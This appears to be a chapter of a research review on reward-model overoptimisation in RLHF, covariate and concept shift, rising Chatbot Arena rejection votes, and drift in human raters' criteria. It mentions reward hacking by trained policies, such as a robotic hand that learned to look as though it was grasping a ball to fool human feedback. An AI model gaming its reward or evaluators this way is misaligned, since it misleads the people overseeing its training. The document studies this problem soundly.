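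Ackermann and colleagues treat overoptimisation as covariate shift with a misspecified reward model. Given unlimited labels on the starting policy's answers, training finds the reward model with the lowest loss on those answers. Once the policy has changed, a different reward model generally has the lowest loss on its current answers. The ordinary estimate is therefore inconsistent, meaning that it doesn't converge on this second model however many old labels there are. The line fitted to a curve in the previous section failed in the same way.

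Their solution is to weight each old pair by the ratio that remains once the raters' choice probability cancels:

w = [π_new(A | prompt) × π_new(B | prompt)] / [π_old(A | prompt) × π_old(B | prompt)]

The correction needs no new labels or answers. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted reward model's loss on the new policy's pairs converges to the lowest achievable loss as the number of old labels grows. But their error bound is proportional to the largest possible weight, which can be enormous. If two answers each have 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and the new policy makes every token 10% more likely, the weight of the pair is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million.

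In theory, the reward model needs retraining after every policy update, which would cost too much. Ackermann and colleagues instead work in rounds:

1. Train a reward model on the old labels, weighted for the current policy. In the first round, all weights are 1.
2. Train the policy against this reward model until it has generated 100,000 answers, with a penalty for moving away from where it started the round.
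3. Reset the optimiser and the value network, which predicts the reward the policy can expect, and start the next round.

The first test used a toy problem in which an action is a point in a square and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. Standard training raised the true reward for a while and then lowered it. With the unmodified weights, the policy came close to the best possible result within three rounds.

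In the main language experiments, the researchers trained policies to summarise Reddit posts or act as a chatbot. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled 278,496 pairs of answers for each starting policy and compared the trained policies' outputs with reference answers. On summaries by Pythia 1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6% after three rounds, averaged over three random seeds. The other tests used one seed each. Summary win rates rose from 47.3% to 75.4% with Pythia 2.8B, from 64.9% to 79.8% with Pythia 6.9B and from 80.5% to 89.6% with Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Chatbot win rates rose less, from 21.3% to 24.5% with Pythia 1B and from 66.1% to 69.5% with Qwen.

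Three rounds took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for standard training. Collecting new human labels would usually take far longer, so these gains are worth the extra time.

### How much of the gain comes from the weights?

The method changes several things at once. Ackermann and colleagues tested some of them separately on the summarisation task, with Pythia 1B and a single seed:

| Training method | Win rate |
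|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.6% |
| Standard, with value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| Standard, with the penalty's reference changed | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

The penalty measures distance from a reference policy. Standard training keeps the starting policy as the reference throughout, whereas the new method updates the reference between rounds. Changing only the reference gave 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained by the full method after three rounds. From the table, we can credit at most the remaining 4.2 points to retraining the reward model, with or without weights. The difference between changing only the reference and running two rounds of the full method is only 1.1 points. Even the 4.2-point figure is uncertain, since the win rates in the main experiment had standard deviations of 2.7 points for standard training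 and 1.7 for three rounds of the full method.

In the later paper *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation, unrelated to importance weights, for why moving the reference helps. They found that resetting the reference led training to flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate. Their theory links flatness to accuracy, and favouring flat regions directly worked better than a KL penalty across several tasks.

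The weights in the language experiments were also almost equal. To reduce their variance, Ackermann and colleagues replaced each ratio r with r/(0.9 + 0.1r), which cannot exceed 10, and then raised the result to the power 0.001. The power alone turns a ratio of 1,000 into 1.007, and with the cap as well, no pair can have a weight above 1.0023. A pair that is 10⁴³ times less likely under the new policy still has a weight of about 0.91. Even if half the pairs had each of these weights, the effective sample size would be over 99% of the actual number. Weights this even barely reduce precision, but they also can't correct much of the shift.

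Ackermann and colleagues say that for their chatbot answers, a power of 0.001 is close to the geometric mean of the per-token probability ratios. But a pair of 106-token answers has 212 tokens, so the geometric mean would correspond to a power of about 0.005. Their smaller power makes the weights flatter than the geometric mean would.

Stronger weights did not clearly help. Without the cap, powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% after two rounds, compared with 64.4% for standard training. The largest power turns a ratio of 1,000 into a weight of 1.23. All four beat standard training, but these runs also moved the reference and retrained the reward model. Retraining more often, which should keep the correction more accurate, gave worse results. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because the value network is unreliable just after each reset.

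An older method, weighted preference optimisation, provides a rougher test. It weights each pair by its probability under the new policy but doesn't divide by its probability under the old policy, so the weights are correct only if the old policy made all answers equally likely. In Ackermann and colleagues' six comparisons, it did better than the unweighted version in three and worse in three.

The ablation leaves out the decisive experiment, which would repeat the full method with every weight set to 1. Retraining might help even without weights, because a new reward model makes slightly different mistakes, and a policy that learned to exploit the previous model's mistakes may no longer benefit from them. The evidence therefore supports the procedure as a whole but hardly tests importance weighting for language models. In the toy problem, where the weights were usable without adjustment,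 the correction worked as the theory predicts.

### New labels in every round

Labelling the new policy's answers avoids extreme weights. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million, and proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, then the researchers trained a new proxy and optimised a policy against it. They ran almost every version with eight random seeds.

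They compared three ways of using the labels: training on all of them, training only on the latest round's, or training on a sample drawn from all rounds but no larger than one round's data. In these comparisons, each round restarted the policy from the original fine-tuned model. All three methods did much better after four rounds than after one, especially when the policy moved far from its starting point. At KL divergences above about 200, the first-round policy's gold score turned negative, while the fourth-round scores stayed positive.

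The version trained only on the latest labels gives the best evidence about covariate shift. Its fourth-round proxy had no more labels than its first-round proxy, so the improvement came from labelling answers closer to those the policy was likely to write. Pooling all the labels worked better still, at least partly because it provided up to four times as much data. The first-round proxies had only 1,000 labels, below the minimum of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found with different models, so a shortage of data may have caused some of the first-round failures.

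The benefits shrank with each round, and most methods improved little after the third. Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each, their formula adds βd log k to the gold score. With β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, as in the earlier example, the second round adds 1.2 points, the third 0.7 and the fourth 0.5. They assumed that α and β stay constant and that each round continues from the last.

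Wolf and colleagues found that continuing from the last policy was risky, because a badly overoptimised policy often failed to recover even with a better reward model. Restarting was the most reliable choice. When the reward models were small, averaging those from different rounds was not clearly better than using the latest one, though combining them helped more when they were larger. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method.

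They also explain why repeated training may not converge. A reward model is stable if it stays the same after developers optimise a policy against it and retrain it on that policy's answers. But a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the best policy, so the usual guarantee that retraining will converge does not apply.

### What a fixed judge leaves out

These experiments show that covariate shift, together with an imperfect reward model, is enough to cause overoptimisation. They can't show how much of the failure with human raters has the same cause, because their labels come from a gold reward model. That model labels a given pair the same way in every round, so P(label | input) cannot change. Its labels are also correct by definition, so the experiments exclude cases where raters can no longer tell which answer is better.

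Gao and colleagues acknowledge the second limit, which is that their setup captures the mismatch between the reward model and the labels but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. They mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. A gold model with the same blind spot as the raters would have counted this as a success.

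Ackermann and colleagues repeated their summarisation experiment with a more realistic replacement for the gold model. GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, provided both the training labels and the final verdicts. The win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4% after three rounds, which makes it less likely that the gains depended on one particular gold model. But GPT-4.1 nano also stayed the same throughout, so this experiment can't test for concept shift either.

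Dou, Liu and colleagues did have humans judge the final answers in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*. Their method adapts the reward model to a new policy without new labels. At each step, they calculate a small change to the reward model that would spread out its scores for different new answers to the same prompt. They then calculate how the changed model would be updated on the old labels, and apply that update to the original model. In effect, old pairs count for more if learning from them also helps to separate the new answers. The new answers have no labels, so there is no way to check within the method whether they are separated in the right order.

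In a blind comparison on 100 prompts, people judged the new policy's summaries against the starting model's. The new policy's win rate rose from 54% in the first round to 77% in the fourth, then fell to 69% in the fifth. With so few prompts, a fall of 8 points could easily be chance, but both dialogue tasks also showed a decline after their third round. People preferred the best policy's summaries to those from standard training 54% of the time, preferred the standard ones 27% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. The old labels evidently still helped produce summaries that people liked. But nobody judged the old pairs again, so the experiment can't show whether preferences had changed.

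A fixed judge also affects which training methods look best. Pooling labels worked well for Wolf and colleagues because a label from the first round was as valid as one from the fourth. If they had replaced the gold model after two rounds with one that preferred shorter answers, half the pooled labels would have reflected the old model's preferences. Training only on the latest labels might then have worked better.

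## Do people judge the same model more harshly as other models improve?

Researchers can use a gold reward model to keep the judge fixed while they change the policy. To find out whether human judges change, they need to keep the model fixed and have people judge it repeatedly. Complaints that a chatbot has got worse can't show whether the judges have changed, because developers often update a model without changing its name, and the people complaining know which product they are using.

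Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found a better record in the public votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can compare language models for free. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models chosen by the site, and presses one of four buttons. Two buttons pick a winner, the third records a tie, and the fourth is "both are bad". The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper by the site's creators, presented the votes as a way to rank models by human preference, but the fourth button also records an absolute judgment that neither answer is good enough.

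That button appeared at the end of April 2023, so Chen and colleagues studied votes from 1 May 2023 to 14 August 2024. They kept only votes between two frozen models, which were either dated versions that vendors publish as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0613, or models with a fixed set of released weights. They dropped 23 model names, such as gemini-pro, that could refer to different versions at different times. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

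Even a frozen model's answers vary over time, because every visitor writes a new prompt. If verdicts on a pair of frozen models become harsher, people may have changed how they would judge the same answers, which is concept shift, or they may be asking harder questions and getting worse answers, which is covariate shift.

### How a threshold affects each kind of verdict

In Chen and colleagues' model of a vote, the two answers have perceived qualities q_A and q_B, and the voter has an acceptance threshold, t. The voter rejects both answers if the better one falls short:

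both are bad if max(q_A, q_B) < t

In this model, a voter rejects both answers if both are worth less than the voter's threshold, and otherwise picks the better one. The model leaves out ties. Suppose answer A is worth 6 and answer B is worth 4. A voter with a threshold of 5 picks A. If the threshold rises to 7, the same voter rejects both, while still thinking that A is better.

Suppose voters compare one pair of models 100 times. The better answer is worth 8 in 60 of the votes and 5 in the other 40, and the stronger model wrote it three-quarters of the time in both groups. With a threshold of 4, voters always find at least one answer acceptable, and the stronger model wins 75 of the 100 votes. With a threshold of 6, voters reject both answers in the 40 votes where the better one is worth 5, and the stronger model wins 45 of the remaining 60, which is still 75%.

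The share stays at 75% only because the rejected comparisons were split like the others. If the stronger model had won all 60 of the first group and 15 of the second, its share would have risen from 75% to 100%. A stable share is therefore something to check in the data, although the Bradley–Terry model gives a reason to expect it. One common way to derive that model is to treat perceived quality as the answer's score plus independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The chance of rejecting both answers is then

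P(both are bad) = exp(−(e^r_A + e^r_B) × e^−t)

where exp(x) means e^x, and r_A and r_B are the scores. With this kind of noise, which answer is better is independent of how good the better one is. If the scores are 2 and 1, raising the threshold from 1.7 to 2.0 raises the share of rejections from 16% to 25%, but A still wins 73% of the remaining votes.

Closer scrutiny can have the same effect as a higher threshold. A voter who notices more flaws and takes one point off both answers votes the same way as a voter whose threshold has risen by one point. Chen and colleagues call both kinds of voter "pickier".

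### Harsher verdicts, steady comparisons

Chen and colleagues gave each pair of models its own baseline and estimated how the share of "both are bad" votes changed from there, so differences between pairs can't affect the result. Within the same pair, the share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with a mean share of 17.1%. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for events that affected all votes in a given week, is about 1.4 to 2.1 points.

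The rate over the whole period was probably lower. Of these votes, 92% came from 2024, and the typical vote was on a pair with only about two months of votes, so the long trend comes from many short, overlapping ones. Among pairs with at least six months of votes, the rise was 1.10 points a month. The month-by-month estimates rose 17.8 points from May 2023 to August 2024, or about 1.2 points a month.

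Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes between May and October 2023 and at least 50 more between February and August 2024. Voters rejected both answers more often in the later period for all fourteen pairs, and the average share of votes rejecting both rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came an average of 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the share rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month, calculated without fitting a regression.

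The site's overall figures did not show any of this, because better answers and harsher judgments roughly cancelled out. Voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although a typical model from the end of the period would be expected to score 78% against a typical model from the start.

The extra "both are bad" votes came almost entirely from votes that would otherwise have gone to one of the answers. The share of these decisive votes fell by 1.62 points a month, while ties hardly changed. If voters had become careless or less able to tell the models apart, the stronger model's share of decisive votes should have moved towards 50%. In 2024, that share had no measured trend (0.00 points a month). Chen and colleagues could have missed a change of up to 1.9 points in either direction over those seven and a half months, but "both are bad" votes rose by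 about 14 points over the same months.

The share did fall in 2023, dropping as much as 9.4 points below its May level in the first months of the study and staying 4 to 6 points below it from December onwards. Chen and colleagues point out that those first months had few votes, on a small set of early models. The evidence for stable comparisons therefore covers only 2024.

### Could the answers have got worse?

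Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on many subsets of the votes to test other explanations:

| Votes included | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| All, adjusted for prompt and conversation | 1.57 | 0.15 |
| Easy English prompts, one turn | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Prompts that recur often | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 | 0.20 |
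| Models with open weights | 2.12 | 0.29 |
| Models with stable answer length | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| All, within periods between any page changes | 1.03 | 0.31 |

The most serious alternative explanation is that prompts became harder. Verdicts do depend on the prompt as well as the models. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that draws on arena-style sites were 1.37 times as likely on very easy queries. Chen and colleagues adjusted for each prompt's language, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven difficulty tags. A single language model had assigned all the tags using the same written criteria, so a tag means the same in 2023 as in 2024. The adjustment barely changed the result.

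But the log contains no prompt text, so the tags may miss an important kind of difficulty. In Chen and colleagues' main estimate, unrecorded features would need 36 times as much influence as the recorded ones to explain the whole rise. This assumes that all prompt features together could explain only 2.6% of the variation in votes on a pair, when the recorded ones already explain 2.0%. If all prompt features could explain 10%, the unrecorded ones would need only 2.7 times as much influence, and at 23% they would need only an equal amount. Seven yes-or-no tags are a crude measure of difficulty, so harder prompts could plausibly account for part of the rise, though probably not all of it. Recurring prompts should give a cleaner test, but they received too few votes to rule out a trend of zero.

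Prompts on the site do change. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a substantial increase in hard and coding prompts after April 2025, after Chen and colleagues' study had ended. But the company had also switched to a new model for tagging prompts. In a test, the new tagger caught 60% of hard prompts and the old one caught 49%, so some of the increase may come from the switch.

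A vendor can also change how it runs a frozen model, such as by adding hidden instructions or limiting answer length. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this in the length of each model's answers, and only eight of the 40 models they checked passed their test for stability. Llama 3 70B's answers grew by 5.9% a month even though its weights were fixed, so either its settings or the prompts must have changed. Still, the rise remained in pairs where both models had stable answer lengths. It also appeared in 17 of the 18 frozen models with the most votes. Separate changes by different vendors are unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern, but a general shift in prompts could.

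The code for the voting page changed 56 times during the study, including 11 changes of at least 50 lines. At those 11 dates, the share of "both are bad" votes moved by an average of 1.6 points, up or down, the same as at 36 arbitrary dates. The change on 7 August 2024 is more suspicious, because traffic surged and that share rose by nearly 9 points. Without that last week of data, the overall trend falls only to 1.56 points a month.

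### The same voters and the newcomers

The average verdict could become harsher without any voter's standards changing if enthusiasts came to the site first and sceptics arrived later. Chen and colleagues tested this by following 24,508 voters who had used the site over at least a month. These voters' share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month compared with their own earlier votes. When the same voter judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, although this estimate rests on only 11,642 votes and has a standard error of 0.68.

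People who started voting later were also stricter. Chen and colleagues compared voters' first recorded votes on the same pairs and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.25 percentage points for each month later that a voter joined. These voters apparently already had higher standards when they joined. That would fit adaptation-level theory in psychology, which holds that people judge things against a reference built from everything similar they have experienced.

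However, the log identifies voters by network address. Several colleagues in one office may share an address, and one person may vote from home, from work and on a phone. The same-voter results could therefore include some changes in who was voting, and some first recorded votes could come from regular visitors on a new connection. But these errors are unlikely to have produced rises of similar size in both analyses.

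### Did better models cause the change?

The average rating of the models on the site rose almost in a straight line (its correlation with calendar time was .99), so the votes can't separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that grew steadily, such as general familiarity with AI. The arrivals of new top-rated models don't help much either, because "both are bad" votes rose by 5.0 points when gpt-4o-2024-05-13 appeared but fell by 1.3 points when gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 did.

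The site picks models at random, so voters don't choose whether they see a strong or a weak model before their next vote. If seeing a strong model immediately made people harsher, they would vote "both are bad" more often in the next battle. Chen and colleagues found no such effect. For every 100 rating points added to the better model in the previous battle, the share of "both are bad" votes fell by 0.11 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. This rules out a large reaction to the previous battle, but not a gradual reaction to months of better answers.

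Speech researchers have stronger evidence that better competitors lower absolute scores. They usually ask listeners to rate synthetic voices from 1 to 5 and average the ratings into a mean opinion score. In *Back to the Future* (Le Maguer, King and Harte, 2022), listeners rated the best systems from a 2013 competition alongside modern ones, and the old systems scored a full point lower than they had originally. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) found that systems can lose points when listeners hear them only among other good systems. This can happen without any lasting change in standards, because listeners tend to spread their scores across the scale whatever they are rating. ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric* reports that four later experiments by the 2022 study's team also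 showed that the mean opinion score behaves more like a relative score than an absolute one.

Rankings were much more stable than scores. Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, collected recordings from competitions held between 2008 and 2020 and had 304 new listeners rate them together. For each competition, the systems' new and original scores correlated at 0.91 or higher, but the scores typically differed by between 0.2 and 0.8 points. Because the listeners heard saved recordings, the systems' outputs could not have got worse, as answers on Chatbot Arena could. But the listeners and the mix of systems changed, so the experiment can't show that any individual's standards had changed.

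Standards need not rise as fast as models improve. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026), a talk on Arena's newer data, looks at votes between the site's 25 best models. The share of "both are bad" votes fell from 17–20% before reasoning models to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, and then to about 9%. These models changed constantly, and Gostev says that prompts and expectations did too. In the threshold model, answers have improved relative to the threshold since 2024. We can't tell whether the threshold has kept rising without new votes on frozen models.

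### What this means for training labels

If people judge each answer by how far it exceeds a threshold, raising the threshold for both answers in a comparison lowers both scores by the same amount and leaves the Bradley–Terry probability unchanged. But it lowers the probability of a thumbs-up, because people rate only one answer at a time. Under the same kind of formula, that probability is 1 / (1 + e^−(r − t)), where r is the answer's score and t is the threshold. Suppose a company collected ratings on its old model, whose answers scored 2, when the threshold was 1. It later collected ratings on a new model, whose answers scored 2.5, when the threshold was 1.5. Both models would get a thumbs-up 73% of the time, so a reward model trained on the pooled labels would learn that the new answers are no better than the old.

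If the new answers scored only 2, they would get a thumbs-up 62% of the time, despite being as good as the old ones. If they were also longer, the reward model might learn to penalize long answers, and training would then shorten the policy's answers for no reason. Scores out of five and fixed pass marks have the same problem.

Among the fourteen Arena pairs, the rate at which voters rejected both answers rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. If the two answers in a pair failed independently, the rejection rate for a single answer would have risen from 39% to 48%. But both models tend to fail on the same hard prompts, so the actual rates for single answers would be lower.

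Rising standards can still distort comparisons between models, depending on how developers count "both are bad" votes. Many ranking methods count such a vote as half a win for each model, as Chen and colleagues did in their ratings. In the Gumbel example, with scores of 2 and 1, the true difference is 1. Counting rejections as half-wins reduces the estimated difference to 0.82 when 16% of votes reject both answers, and to 0.72 when 25% do. A higher threshold therefore makes the two models look more alike, even though nobody's preference between them has changed. Developers could avoid this by asking voters which answer is better and, separately, whether each is acceptable.

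A leaderboard built on comparisons can't show whether people have started judging all models equally more harshly. LMArena keeps its scores on a common scale by fixing one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points. The other scores are relative to Mixtral's, so they would stay the same if voters came to find all the models less acceptable to the same degree.

Changes in who does the rating can also move absolute labels. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, some annotators averaged 2.30 out of 5 and others up to 3.65. Replacing lenient raters with strict ones would therefore look like a drop in quality. The annotators' rankings agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs. Even one person's labels can shift in a few days. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), an annotator marked 5.6% of items from recent research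 papers as "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in another on a different day. Because the items were in random order, this shift affected comparisons between groups of items much less than the overall rate.

Some developers should not try to remove the drift. If people now need more from an answer than they did in 2023, a recent thumbs-down is a better guide to what will satisfy them than an old thumbs-up. The harm comes from pooling old and recent ratings as if they measured the same thing.

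Raters' comparisons can also change over time. Finkelstein, Camp and Clark (2023), in *Importance of Human Factors in Text-To-Speech Evaluations*, found that changes in individual raters' behaviour over time add variance to preference tests as well as to opinion scores. A rise in the threshold cancels out of a comparison only if it is the same for both answers. If voters became stricter about factual errors but not about poor style, they would start to prefer the more accurate answer in some pairs where they used to prefer the better-written one. The stronger model's share of votes on Chatbot Arena could still stay flat if stronger models gained about as many votes from the change as they lost.

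## Do raters change their criteria or only how strictly they apply them?

Suppose raters score answers out of ten for accuracy and for style, weighted equally. Answer A gets 8 for accuracy and 4 for style, for an overall score of 6. Answer B gets 5 and 9, for an overall score of 7. If the raters become stricter and take a point off every answer, the scores fall to 5 and 6, and B still wins. But if they start to give accuracy 70% of the weight and style 30%, A scores 6.8 and B scores 6.2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the share of raters who choose A rises from 27% to 65%.

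A ranking of answers can reverse when raters change how much weight they give each criterion, but not when they only become equally stricter about every answer. Becoming stricter about a single criterion counts as a change in weights, and so does adding a criterion, because its weight used to be zero.

An answer that is better on both criteria is preferred under any positive weights. A change in weights can therefore reverse an old preference only if the comparison involved a trade-off. Such comparisons probably become more common as models stop producing answers that are worse in every way.

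### Scientists rating the same idea twice

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) looked for changes in both raters' criteria and their strictness. The study asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in each of two surveys, typically about three weeks apart. A language model wrote six of the ideas. The seventh, a control, summarized a recent paper close to the researcher's own field and appeared in both surveys without warning. The researchers gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10 and rated it on eight criteria, including originality, clarity and ease of implementation, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

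The control's overall score rose by 0.44 points on average, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general drift. Individual scores were much less steady, with a test–retest reliability of 0.586, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score twice. One person's score had to change by about 4.4 points before Zhang and colleagues could rule out ordinary noise.

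A regression estimated the weights by predicting the overall score from the eight criteria, with each weight allowed to differ between the surveys. An idea that scored one standard deviation higher on clarity scored 0.55 points higher overall. The difference was 0.44 points for originality and only 0.02 for departing from the field's usual paradigm. No weight changed significantly between the surveys.

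Moderate changes could still have gone undetected. The larger weights had standard errors of 0.07 to 0.10, so a weight would probably have had to change by at least 0.2, nearly half the weight on originality, to reach significance. The regression also averages over all the researchers, so if some came to care more about originality and others less, the changes would cancel out.

Between the surveys, Zhang and colleagues used the first ratings to tune an AI judge, which then chose the AI ideas for the second survey. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but after the team subtracted the change in each researcher's rating of the control, they scored 0.156 points lower. The team concluded that tuning a system to human judgements from one point in time had produced only a temporary improvement.

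The data are too imprecise to establish this. The interval for the corrected result runs from −0.766 to 0.454, which includes both the original gain of 0.29 and a sizeable loss. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control, because each researcher rated only one control. On average, 2.8 of the six AI ideas also appeared in both surveys. Without these shared ideas, the gain was 0.57 before correction and 0.12 after, and the corrected gain was again not significant.

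The correction also assumes that ratings of AI ideas would have drifted as much as ratings of the human-written control. In a separate group, 24 researchers rated the same seven ideas in both surveys, and their scores rose by only 0.13, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51. If ratings in the main group also drifted by 0.13, a gain of 0.16 would remain.

If the rise in the control's score was real, it was the opposite of what happened in Arena, where votes on frozen models grew harsher. The surrounding outputs may explain the difference. Arena's visitors had many months to get used to better models, while the researchers saw the control next to AI ideas that they rated much lower. That contrast may have made the control look better. The quality of the ideas just before the control in the same survey had no significant effect on its score, but the experiment couldn't test for a slower effect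 across the two surveys.

### Average weights and individual weights

LMArena estimates how much style features, such as an answer's length and formatting, affect its visitors' votes, and it found that these estimates also stayed fairly stable between 17 April and 25 July 2025. That is only about three months, and the estimates don't measure criteria other than style. Visitors could have started to care more about accuracy and less about completeness without the estimates changing.

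Changes in the models' scores over the same period don't reliably show whether visitors' criteria changed. In May 2025 LMArena introduced an interface that lets visitors continue a conversation after voting. Two new models then continue it, with the winning answer in their context. When the company included these later votes, the scores of all the Gemini models fell, which could have happened without any change in the visitors' criteria.

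Both findings concern averages over many people. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, estimated weights for each person separately. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, with each patient described by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 choices over up to two weeks. The researchers drew most of the patients at random from the same distribution in every session, so a covariate shift can't explain a lasting change in how people chose.

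When people faced the same choice again, they changed their answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some people came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. Another 153 people were less stable than the median in both their answers and their estimated weights. Models trained on one session of this group's choices usually made more errors the further ahead they predicted.

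Much of this instability may be noise. Sixty choices are not many for estimating eight weights, so the estimates would vary even if the person's real weights stayed the same. The measure of total reweighting also adds up squared changes between consecutive sessions, so it can only grow. A more convincing sign of real change is that models fitted to two of the same person's sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone can't distinguish a considered change of mind from fatigue or wavering attention.

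### Criteria that form during grading

Zhang's and Keswani's teams chose the list of criteria in advance, but people who evaluate AI outputs at work often have to write their own. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of nine industry practitioners doing this. They graded a model's attempts to extract the names of entities from tweets, and wrote criteria that an automatic checker could apply. The study found that people need criteria to grade outputs, but that they also have to do some grading before they can work out what their criteria are. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift.

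Five of the nine practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two, for example, had required every entity the model extracted to be a proper noun. After seeing how often outputs broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. This relaxed one criterion, but it didn't affect all outputs equally. An output with nine proper nouns out of ten would now pass, while one with three out of ten would still fail.

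Some practitioners went back and changed earlier grades, which is a concept shift within a single session. Another practitioner twice gave an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with previous grades, so labels can look stable even after a rater's judgement has changed.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher et al., 2026) separated the two stages more cleanly by having five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users write criteria after reading only a prompt, then revise them after reading three models' answers. The dietitians and teachers wrote no criteria about visual formatting at first, but after seeing the answers the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 and the teachers 1.8. One dietitian ruled out paleo diets and carb cycling only after an answer had recommended them.

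That dietitian had probably disapproved of those diets all along and hadn't thought to say so. The formatting criteria are harder to interpret, because the experts may have already cared about layout or started to care when they saw it done well. Szymanski and colleagues found that experts, lay users and five language models given the same task all moved towards criteria based on features that the answers happened to contain. The study had no group that revised its criteria without seeing answers, so some of the additions may have come from thinking about the task for longer.

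It is unclear whether criteria eventually settle. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled them, because the practitioners were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw. Two later studies found less change. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), eight domain experts tested a tool that uses a language model to compare records, such as essays or patient descriptions, and derive criteria from them. Five of the experts added one or two criteria when they first inspected the list. An emergency surgeon, for instance, added age after noticing that blood loss is more serious in children. After that, the experts rarely returned to the list and mostly adjusted how the criteria combined into scores. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) likewise reports no major structural changes to a set of criteria after experts used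 the chatbot being evaluated.

In both cases, the criteria already drew on real examples. The tool had derived its list from the records, and the chatbot's experts had reviewed some of its outputs while developing theirs. The studies are therefore compatible with criteria drift, and suggest that it slows once people have seen a representative range of outputs. A new model with unfamiliar strengths and mistakes could restart the drift.

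### When every answer meets a criterion

Better answers can also make it look as if raters have changed their criteria when they haven't. Suppose the raters from the first example now give accuracy 70% of the weight, so 65% of them choose A. A better model then raises both answers' accuracy scores to 10 and leaves their style scores at 4 for A and 9 for B. The overall scores become 8.2 for A and 9.7 for B, and only 18% of raters choose A. It may look as if the raters care less about accuracy, but they still give it 70% of the weight.

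Researchers call a criterion saturated when every answer meets it. A saturated criterion adds the same amount to every score, so which answer wins depends on the remaining criteria. If raters still give each criterion the same weight, this change is a pure covariate shift.

The new comparisons also can't be used to estimate how much raters care about accuracy, because the answers being compared are equally accurate and the weight on accuracy multiplies a difference of zero. A reward model trained only on these comparisons could give accuracy no weight and still predict every choice as well as possible. It would then fail to penalise a policy that started making errors again. Older labels, collected on worse answers, may therefore be more informative about a saturated criterion than new ones.

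To find out whether raters have changed how much weight they give a criterion, researchers need answers that differ on it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which studies what happens when developers replace an AI judge with a newer version, recommends altering one criterion at a time and making matched placebo edits. For accuracy, a researcher could insert a factual error into one copy of an answer and make a harmless change of similar size to another. If the error now reduces the answer's votes more than it used to, relative to the harmless change, raters probably give accuracy more weight than before.

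If accuracy saturates and raters keep the same weights, a given difference in style should affect votes as much as before. Its effect should grow if raters begin to exaggerate the differences that remain. Arena's style estimates were stable over three months, which fits unchanged weights better but doesn't rule out a slow change.

### Replacing saturated criteria in training

Some developers now train models on explicit lists of criteria, called rubrics. In the usual version, which Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe, an AI judge scores the answer on each criterion and the reward is a weighted sum:

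reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Here s₁ is the answer's score on the first criterion, w₁ is that criterion's weight, and K is the number of criteria. A common training method samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If every answer gains two points from a criterion, the average also rises by two, so the criterion has no effect on what the policy learns.

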